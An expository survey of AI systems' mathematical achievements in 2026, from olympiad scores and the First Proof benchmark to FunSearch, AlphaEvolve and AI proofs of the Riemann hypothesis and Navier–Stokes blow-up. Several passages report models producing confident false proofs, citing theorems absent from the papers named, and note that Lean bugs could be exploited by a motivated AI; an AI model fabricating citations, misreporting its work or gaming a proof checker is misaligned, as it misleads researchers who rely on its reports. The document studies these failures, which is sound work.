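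In July 2026 AI systems scored full marks, 42 points, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits the Chinese company RedNote with a perfect score, and *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports one for Huawei as well. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished. RedNote allowed no human intervention and submitted its solutions to the organisers for marking. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42.

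The techniques are now public too. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a search in which one model writes 128 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. The search accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks produce a usable verdict and all of those verdicts are favourable. If no proof passes, the model revises the 32 best attempts and the process repeats, for up to eight rounds.

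A perfect score shows that a system can find short proofs where they exist. Unlike researchers, contestants know that every problem has a solution, that it needs no advanced theory, and that a talented teenager can find it in an afternoon. If the problem begins with "prove that", they also know that the statement is true. An independent statement could not appear in the contest, because the organisers would have no solution to mark against.

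### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, gets closer to ordinary research. Its questions come from its contributors' own work, and the contributors have answered them but not yet published the answers. In the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions with encrypted answers and gave the public a week to try them (*First Proof*, 2026). They did not grade the attempts or check how much human help they involved.

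*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the tests themselves. Each question came with a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors had first tried their questions on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and no model had solved any of the ten questions in the final set. Four systems then had 24 hours to work without human help, and 30 experts refereed the anonymous solutions much as they would for a journal.

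Seven of the ten questions had a passing answer from at least one system. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six and could not submit an answer to a seventh because of a technical fault. ProofCouncil is a harness, software that calls AI models many times and combines the results. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which ran without a harness, passed on five.

The quality of the solutions varied greatly. On a question about a heat equation with random noise, ProofCouncil found a new route to the answer and proved a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. On a question in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the contributor, Larry Guth, which contains no such theorem. Referees repeatedly found that the solutions gave great detail on the routine steps and little on the hard ones.

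The third round, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative marks, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives a scale from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. The models in the table are those listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

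| System | Models used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, without a harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

Every question was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that the cost of running OpenAI's model on all ten questions fell from $117 in the second round to $36 in the third. MerLean got fewer right than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so harnesses don't always help. Das reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's model, had full marks on the olympiad problems less than three months earlier. Olympiad scores are evidently a poor guide to how a system will do on research questions.

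First Proof still uses only questions that somebody has already answered with a proof of a dozen pages or fewer, so the accepted axioms are enough to settle each one.

AI models score much lower on problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI models $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled 3 per cent of them, and the other four models settled none. Some of the gap with First Proof arises because Bloom picked the problems for interest and difficulty, and some because the proofs had to be in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent working in Lean settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, from a less selective list, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number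 sequences.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Program search doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance, because a computer can score each attempt. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, was the first well-known system to find new mathematics this way using a language model. Its main example was the cap set problem.

The cap set problem concerns points with n coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In dimension 2 there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In the card game Set, which corresponds to dimension 4, a player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without a "set" among them.

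In dimension 8 there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The 256 points that use only 0s and 1s form an easy cap set. Among these points, no coordinate can take three different values, so three points on a line would have to agree in every coordinate, which would make them the same point. Mathematicians had used cleverer constructions to find cap sets of 496 points. There are 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible sets, far too many to check one by one.

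FunSearch does not ask the language model for a set of points. It asks for a short piece of a program that builds one:

1. The researchers write a fixed program that sorts the 6,561 points by priority and goes down the list, adding each point unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen. They leave open only the function that assigns the priorities. The first version gives every point the same priority.
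2. The language model receives two of the better versions found so far, in order of their scores, and writes another in the same style.
3. A scorer runs the program with the new version. It discards versions that crash or take too long, and gives the others a score equal to the number of points in the resulting cap set.
4. The new version joins a pool from which FunSearch draws the examples for later prompts, favouring high scores. The pool consists of several separate groups. From time to time FunSearch deletes the worst half of the groups and restarts them with good programs from the rest, so that the search does not get stuck on one mediocre idea.

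After roughly a million attempts, one version of the program produced a cap set of 512 points. This result is easy to confirm. Any two points lie on exactly one line, and simple arithmetic gives the third point on it. The 512 points make 130,816 pairs, and for each pair a computer checks that the third point is not in the set. The check doesn't depend on the language model, so it doesn't matter that the model was unreliable and most of what it wrote was useless.

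A program is also easier to learn from than a list of 512 points. In a closely related problem, the researchers read the best programs, noticed a symmetry, and limited the search to sets that had it, which led to a better result for high dimensions. The largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points, where C is a constant. FunSearch raised the best known lower bound for C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The upper bound, from 2016, is about 2.756.

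The discovery proves that a cap set of 512 points exists in dimension 8 but leaves open whether one of 513 points exists. The axioms settle that question, because checking a finite number of sets would answer it, although no computer could finish the check.

Other searches have infinitely many candidates. If an example exists, a finite calculation can confirm it, as it could a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, so the question can be independent of the axioms only if no example exists. The search then never ends, as may be true for Antihydra. Program search can therefore succeed only on questions that the axioms settle. A failed search doesn't show whether examples are rare or don't exist, or whether the axioms could prove that none exist.

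### AlphaEvolve and its successors

DeepMind replaced FunSearch with AlphaEvolve in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses the same cycle with stronger language models, and can rewrite whole programs of hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch changed a single short function. The program can also be a search method that looks for the mathematical object.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, from Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needs 49. Expanding the products and comparing coefficients is enough to check the new method. Within a month, other researchers found a method with 48 multiplications that does not need complex numbers.

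Another AlphaEvolve record lasted only weeks. It concerned a constant that compares how many different sums and differences a set of whole numbers can produce. AlphaEvolve raised the constant's lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Robert Gerbicz, working without AlphaEvolve, then raised it to 1.1730. He started from the kind of construction that AlphaEvolve had improved and took it much further, using a set far too large to write down.

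Later in 2025, Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several fields. *AI for Mathematics* says their account covers both successes and limitations. A person still had to supply a scorer for each problem, and many important questions have no useful score, because a proof that is 90 per cent complete may be worth nothing.

General-purpose models, which don't need a scorer, have since overtaken both systems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 of them as counterexamples and most of the rest as general proofs, so finding examples is now a minority of what AI contributes to mathematics.

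### When there is nothing to prove

Almost all these tests reward a system for finding an answer, so they are poor at measuring what it does when the request is impossible. A few experiments have measured this directly.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a language model to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements. A former olympiad medallist checked and improved the results, which left 504. One original problem is to find all functions f from the integers of at least 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers such that f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) for a fixed positive integer c. The only solution is the zero function. The altered problem is to prove that a nonzero solution exists.

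A response counted as a failure if it missed the error and gave a "proof" of the false statement. GPT-5, the best of the ten models, did this 29 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.5 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 70 per cent. A language model classified the responses, and its labels matched people's on 95 per cent of a sample of 250.

Newer models have replaced all of these, but it is still useful to know that GPT-5 accepted false statements more often when it could not solve the original problem. On the problems that called for a proof, it accepted 21.5 per cent of the false statements when it could solve the original and 47.7 per cent when it could not. Nobody can prove or refute an independent statement from the axioms in question, so the 47.7 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how GPT-5 would have treated one.

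Telling models to check the statement first helped, and it helped DeepSeek a great deal, but asking them how confident they were hardly helped. When Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models choose among four of their own responses, the models often chose a false proof over a response that pointed out the mistake.

The problem persisted as models got better at mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It also introduces BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements made from recent research papers, and concludes that language models still frequently claim to prove such statements. *Soohak* (2026) uses questions with contradictions or missing assumptions, where the correct response is to explain why there is no definite answer. It reports that models often give persuasive wrong solutions to the hard ones.

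One question in First Proof's second round asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The contributors themselves could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that proving it for all p up to 1/3 would be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and some further values, and its answer passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA claimed the whole range up to 1/3. Both relied on lemmas that the referees could not find in the papers cited for them, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas.

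Incentives explain some of this behaviour. At the olympiad, a wrong proof scores zero, the same as a blank page, so there is no reason not to guess. The search in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* returns its highest-ranked proof even if no attempt has passed the search's own checks. Negative marks in First Proof's third round changed the incentive, and Siege withheld five solutions. Under the same rules, Humanize still submitted proofs with major errors.

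Requiring a Lean proof is a more reliable remedy. AxiomProver, for instance, translates a problem into Lean, and a separate program checks every step of its proof. If Lean's axioms are consistent, a correct checker will never accept a false statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reports that five journals have accepted papers based on AxiomProver's work.

But all the impossible tasks in these experiments were false or badly posed, and none was independent of the axioms. A false statement usually has a refutation that a system can find if it looks for one, as AlphaProof does. CH can be stated in Lean, whose axioms are somewhat stronger than ZFC but also leave CH independent. A system that searched in Lean for both a proof and a disproof would never find either, and an observer couldn't tell CH from a conjecture that was merely very hard. To get further,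 the system would have to try instead to prove that the axioms don't settle CH.

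## Long-open conjectures that AI has settled

It is usually hard to rule out that a famous conjecture is independent of the axioms until somebody proves or disproves it. In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open problems, including some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics, and the existing axioms were enough to settle each of the cases below. For most of these conjectures, the logical form already ruled out the kind of independence that the continuum hypothesis has.

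### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid can give more. Two points on a grid with spacing 1 are √65 apart if they differ by 1 in one coordinate and 8 in the other, or by 4 and 7, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. Counting every order and direction, a point far from the edge has 16 others at this distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance 1. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so larger grids can give more neighbours per point, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

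Erdős conjectured that for any ε > 0, every set of n points in the plane has fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1 once n is large enough. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the construction:

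1. Think of the grid points as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Replace these with the integers of a larger number system, called a number field. The integers of a suitable field form a regular grid in a space with f complex coordinates, where f can be as large as we like.
2. Find many elements of the field with absolute value exactly 1 in every coordinate. In the ordinary complex numbers, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. In the larger field, a prime such as 101 can split into f pairs of factors, and the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with f. Not every combination gives a number, but a counting argument shows that enough of them do.
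3. Allow a fixed denominator, take all the grid points in a bounded region, and keep only one complex coordinate of each. This gives a set of points in the plane. If x is one of them and u is an element from step 2, then x + u is exactly distance 1 from x, and for enough choices of x it is also in the set.
4. Let f grow. The number of points grows exponentially with f, and so does the number of elements u. The average number of neighbours is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points.

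Step 4 works only if the fields do not become too complicated as f grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich constructed suitable sequences of fields in the 1960s. Erdős's grid corresponds to a single field with f = 1, and the new idea in the model's proof was to use infinitely many fields.

The simplified proof gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, made each step more efficient and raised ε to 0.014. According to *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), a certificate by Tseng then raised it to about 0.0316. The best upper bound, from 1984, limits ε to at most 1/3.

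The model produced its proof in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. Mathematicians inside and outside OpenAI checked the proof by reading it. Noga Alon writes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. According to Thomas Bloom, they missed the answer because finding it required someone to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the relevant part of number theory.

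The conjecture concerns only large enough n, so no single set of points could have refuted it. The disproof needed infinitely many sets and a proof that covered them all, which a program search like FunSearch could not have produced alone. Tarski's algorithm for the real numbers can decide whether some set of n points has k unit distances, so the conjecture is still equivalent to an arithmetical statement, and forcing could not have shown it independent.

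Timothy Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and guessed that the disproof needed few. But he expected AI to solve problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

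### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from an early version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that no one had made progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computation at the company's prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

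OpenAI's model answered a question of Erdős about colouring. Suppose we colour every pair among N people with one of k colours. If N is large enough, some three people must have all their pairs in the same colour. The smallest such N is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. The model proved that this smallest N eventually grows faster than Cᵏ for every constant C. For any particular C, one example is enough to refute the claim that the smallest N never exceeds Cᵏ, and the theorem guarantees that such an example exists.

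Another result refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is further from arithmetic. One can build an infinite-dimensional algebra, called a von Neumann algebra, from any infinite group. Alain Connes conjectured that two different groups of a certain kind never give the same algebra. Each of these groups has only as many elements as there are whole numbers, so sets of whole numbers can encode the groups and the relations between their algebras. Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem therefore applies to the conjecture, and forcing could not have shown it independent either.

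The other results include the first proof, from August, that non-sofic groups exist. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as we like.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for deciding whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. A proof of any one of the four statements in the official problem counts as a solution.

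| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unbounded | none | every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | repeating periodically | none | every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | unbounded | a smooth force may act | some flow breaks down |
| D | repeating periodically | a smooth force may act | some flow breaks down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. Its total energy stays finite. An infinite force would break any flow, so the difficulty was to keep the force smooth while the speed grew without limit. Several terms in the equations also grow without limit, but they cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

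OpenAI gave statements A and B to different groups of AI agents from statements C and D. The agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

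In a dispute about credit, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning about work he was doing with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, Scientific American reports. OpenAI denies this. It says that rumours of a solution prompted its effort and that it saw none of their work before they published it. It also says that Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority for a result about the Euler equations with an outside force.

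The September proof left A and B open, since neither allows an outside force. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, making heavy use of AI, proved that a flow can break down with no outside force. This is stronger than the September result, because a force of zero counts as smooth. Tao (2026) describes their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao also lists a Lean formalisation. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the numerical calculation at the centre of the proof was still unpublished.

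A breakdown statement has the form "there are a starting flow and a force such that every candidate for a smooth solution fails". A smooth flow is determined by its values at points with rational coordinates, so sets of whole numbers can encode flows and forces. Shoenfield's theorem applies to statements of this form, so forcing could not have shown the question to be independent. The existing axioms might still have left it open through the kind of incompleteness Gödel found, but the proof showed that they did not.

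### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. The release includes faster algorithms for multiplying integers and for the Fourier transform, a proof that randomness does not help computers with very little memory, and some results in logic.

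OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company published Lean proofs for many but not all of the results, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on how many problems it had tried. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, as of late November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, although several without one had been withdrawn. He also warned that Lean still had bugs that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit.

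The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint involves two variables, with the value of either one determining the other. For k = 5, one such constraint is "x − y leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5".

If all the constraints can hold at once, we can easily find a solution by picking a variable, trying each of its k values, and following the constraints to the other variables. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if even a few constraints must fail. More precisely, he conjectured that for every ε > 0, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to tell games where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions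 a computer can check quickly.

The conjecture matters because it determines how well fast algorithms can approximate many other problems. One example is Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always finds a division with at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, and the release also proves this directly.

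The theorem has a Lean proof. It is an arithmetical statement, because whole numbers can describe programs, games and running times. It says that for every ε there is a k, together with a program that translates other hard problems into games. A single example could not refute a statement of this form, because showing that one such program fails does not rule out the rest.

### When the axiom of choice matters

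The October release also has a bound of six for the chromatic number of the plane, a problem where the choice of axioms could matter more. This number is the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. A pattern of hexagons shows that seven colours are enough, and in 2018 Aubrey de Grey found a finite set of points that needs five.

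Saharon Shelah and Alexander Soifer showed in 2003 that a chromatic number can depend on the axiom of choice. In one of their examples, two real numbers are neighbours if one minus the other is √2 plus a rational number, and neighbours must have different colours.

With the axiom of choice, two colours are enough. Put two numbers in the same class if they differ by q + n√2, where q is rational and n is an integer. Choose one representative from each class, and colour each number according to whether n is even or odd in its difference from its representative. Neighbours have values of n that differ by exactly 1, so their colours differ. The argument uses choice to pick the representatives, because there are infinitely many classes and no rule for picking one from each.

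If we replace the full axiom of choice with the assumption that every set of real numbers has a well-defined length, while keeping enough choice for the usual theory of length, then even an infinite list of colours, one for each whole number, is not enough. At least one colour would have to cover a set of positive length, and any such set contains pairs of numbers at every sufficiently small distance from each other. Some of these distances have the form √2 plus a rational number, since we can choose a rational slightly greater than −√2. So two neighbours would have the same colour.

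A proof that the plane needs at least six colours can't depend on the axiom of choice in this way. A theorem of de Bruijn and Erdős, which does use choice, shows that if the plane needs six colours, then so does some finite set of points. A finite calculation can check that set, so the set, and therefore the plane, would need six colours whether or not we accept choice. A proof that six colours are enough also wouldn't depend on choice if it described the colouring explicitly, as the hexagon pattern does. It might depend on choice if it showed only that every finite set of points can be coloured with six colours.

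### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, can also be stated in terms of counting primes. A number near x has a roughly 1/log x chance of being prime, and adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to n. The hypothesis is that the error in this estimate is never much larger than √n. For n = 10¹², there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000, while √n is 1,000,000.

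AI systems had made partial progress before November. Earlier in the year, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result about the zeros. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nonreal zeros are at most 3/8 from the line with real part 1/2. This limits the error in the prime count to roughly n^(7/8), and Aaronson notes that it already has most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

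On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The timeline runs from OpenAI's October release to 16 November, less than six weeks.

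Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The analogue limits how many solutions certain equations can have in finite number systems. In a simplified version of Stepanov's method, we show that an equation has few solutions by constructing a nonzero polynomial of degree d that has every solution as a root repeated at least m times. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots, so if there are N solutions, then mN is at most d, and N is at most d/m. This bound is very good if we can make m large without making d grow too fast.

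The same idea is hard to use for ordinary primes, because a root is repeated if the polynomial's derivatives are also zero there, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude first worked in a simpler setting, where they found new ideas that suggested replacing repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts, with each lift replacing one repetition. Alpöge says this is the step that would most astonish other mathematicians.

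Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It is hard to tell how much the result depended on him. In the post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) describes him as unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI, and suspects that this reflects both his skill and his access to better models and more computing power.

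### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. According to Häggström, the AI's explanation in ordinary language is more than 250,000 pages long. That was too long to check in the traditional way, so mathematicians and programmers checked the code.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code within a day and obtained the same raw proof file. They ran the checkers on this file instead of on the code, so that any malicious instructions hidden in the code could not interfere. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, which also comes with a formal proof of its own reliability.

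In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes further checks, which he ran with Claude's help on his university's computers. He compiled every file, listed the axioms, passed every file through Lean's kernel a second time, and then used an independent kernel to check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. None found an error.

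On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Another has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein's group checked the shorter edition with six kernels, all of which accepted it.

These checks leave a small question about which axioms the proof needs. Lean's axioms are roughly as strong as ZFC plus the assumption that certain very large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist, so a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that a theorem follows from ZFC alone. Nobody knows of a famous conjecture in number theory that needs inaccessible cardinals, and it would be very surprising if the Riemann hypothesis were the first. Even then, the hypothesis would be true as long as Lean's axioms are consistent.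 If it were false, some number would violate Lagarias's inequality, and a calculation could prove this in Lean, contradicting the original proof.

Many of the people who checked the proof could not have explained how it works. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of several AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves in full. Tao's first impression was that the argument uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

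### VP ≠ VNP and matrix multiplication

Two results about the limits of computation came within days of the Riemann proof. The first is about the permanent, a relative of the determinant. For a 2×2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger n×n tables, both combine the same n! products, but the determinant subtracts half of them while the permanent adds them all. This difference seems to make the permanent much harder to compute. A standard method computes the determinant in about n³ steps by turning every entry below the diagonal into zero, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

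In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the more famous P ≠ NP. The conjecture implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n×n matrix grows faster than any fixed power of n. OpenAI's August results included a lower bound of order n⁴/log n for one restricted kind of computation. The October release showed that writing the permanent as a determinant requires a matrix of size at least order n³, up from the previous bound of order n². Neither result rules out that some larger fixed power of n is enough. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP in November.

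The other result concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which is the smallest number such that multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps for large n. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Strassen's method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. AlphaEvolve's method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.79 when applied in the same way. Other methods had already brought the exponent down to about 2.37.

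In October, OpenAI's model lowered the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to 9/4, and on 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better. Doubling the size of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by at least about 4.76 in the long run, compared with 8 for the school method. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that ω was 2. He had not expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP.

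The two halves of this result differ in logical form. A single example could refute the lower bound, because a way to multiply n×n matrices with fewer than n^(9/4) multiplications, for even one n, would give an exponent below 9/4 when applied repeatedly to blocks. The upper bound is the claim that methods exist with exponents as close to 9/4 as we like, and no single method would prove or refute that. VP ≠ VNP is similar in form to the upper bound. It means that for every fixed power of n, there is some n for which computing the permanent takes more steps than that power allows. All three statements are arithmetical, so forcing could not have shown any of them independent.

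Aaronson assumes for now that both proofs are correct, since OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly supported their results with Lean proofs. He thinks people may take years to understand the solutions.

### Truth without understanding

Some mathematicians object that a proof nobody can read is of little use. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. In messages published by her husband, Aaronson, she wrote on the night after the paper's release that it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't apply, and that it relied on a bizarre new code that bore no resemblance to those researchers had been using.

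She complained mainly about the writing, but thought there was a lot to learn from the proof. When she asked Astra for two of the key claims, it put them together from statements scattered across the paper. So the paper contained the information, but not in a form that a reader could easily use.

Persiflage tells students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not being first to a proof by pressing a button. In the same post, Persiflage still welcomes the Riemann proof because it gives people who want to understand mathematics much more to understand.

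The objection gives no reason to doubt that the conjectures are settled. Whether a theorem follows from the axioms doesn't depend on anyone being able to follow the proof, and Lean's checkers are more reliable than a tired referee. Mathematicians faced the same problem before AI, when the first proof of the four-colour theorem, in 1976, relied on a computer to check far more cases than anyone could check by hand.

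The unit distance disproof suggests that mathematicians can quickly come to understand an AI's result. Nine mathematicians published a shorter version within weeks, and by August other researchers had used related ideas to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, another well-known conjecture associated with Erdős. Bloom asked whether the disproof had taught us something new about the problem, and answered with only a "moderated yes". It showed that number theory is more relevant to geometry than people had suspected, but it didn't provide powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

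The unit distance argument, though, fits in a few pages and uses ideas that number theorists already knew. The November results are at different stages. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu have written a readable proof that the unforced Euler equations can break down, while Tao thinks the Navier–Stokes paper needs more work before it is a proper, professionally written proof. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis shrank more than 200-fold in five days, but a short program is not necessarily a clear explanation. New results are also arriving much faster than people can study the old ones.

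## AI proofs that something cannot be proved or computed

OpenAI's October release also includes a few theorems that something cannot be proved or computed. One is that an old principle about infinite sets does not imply the axiom of choice. Another is that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. Of the AI results so far, these most resemble the work of Gödel, Cohen and Turing.

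### The Partition Principle

Suppose a function f sends each member of a set A to a member of a set B, and reaches every member of B. The Partition Principle is the claim that B is then no larger than A, meaning that each member of B can be paired with a different member of A. The axiom of choice is the claim that we can do this by pairing each member of B with a member of A that f sends to it.

For example, let f send 1 and 3 to "odd", and 2 and 4 to "even". The axiom of choice requires us to send "odd" to 1 or 3 and "even" to 2 or 4. The Partition Principle also allows us to send "odd" to 2 and "even" to 4.

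For finite sets, we can always do both without a special axiom. For an infinite example, put two real numbers in the same group if their difference is rational. The axiom of choice gives us a representative of every group. The Partition Principle implies only that there are no more groups than real numbers. ZF alone doesn't prove this, even though it sounds too obvious to need an axiom.

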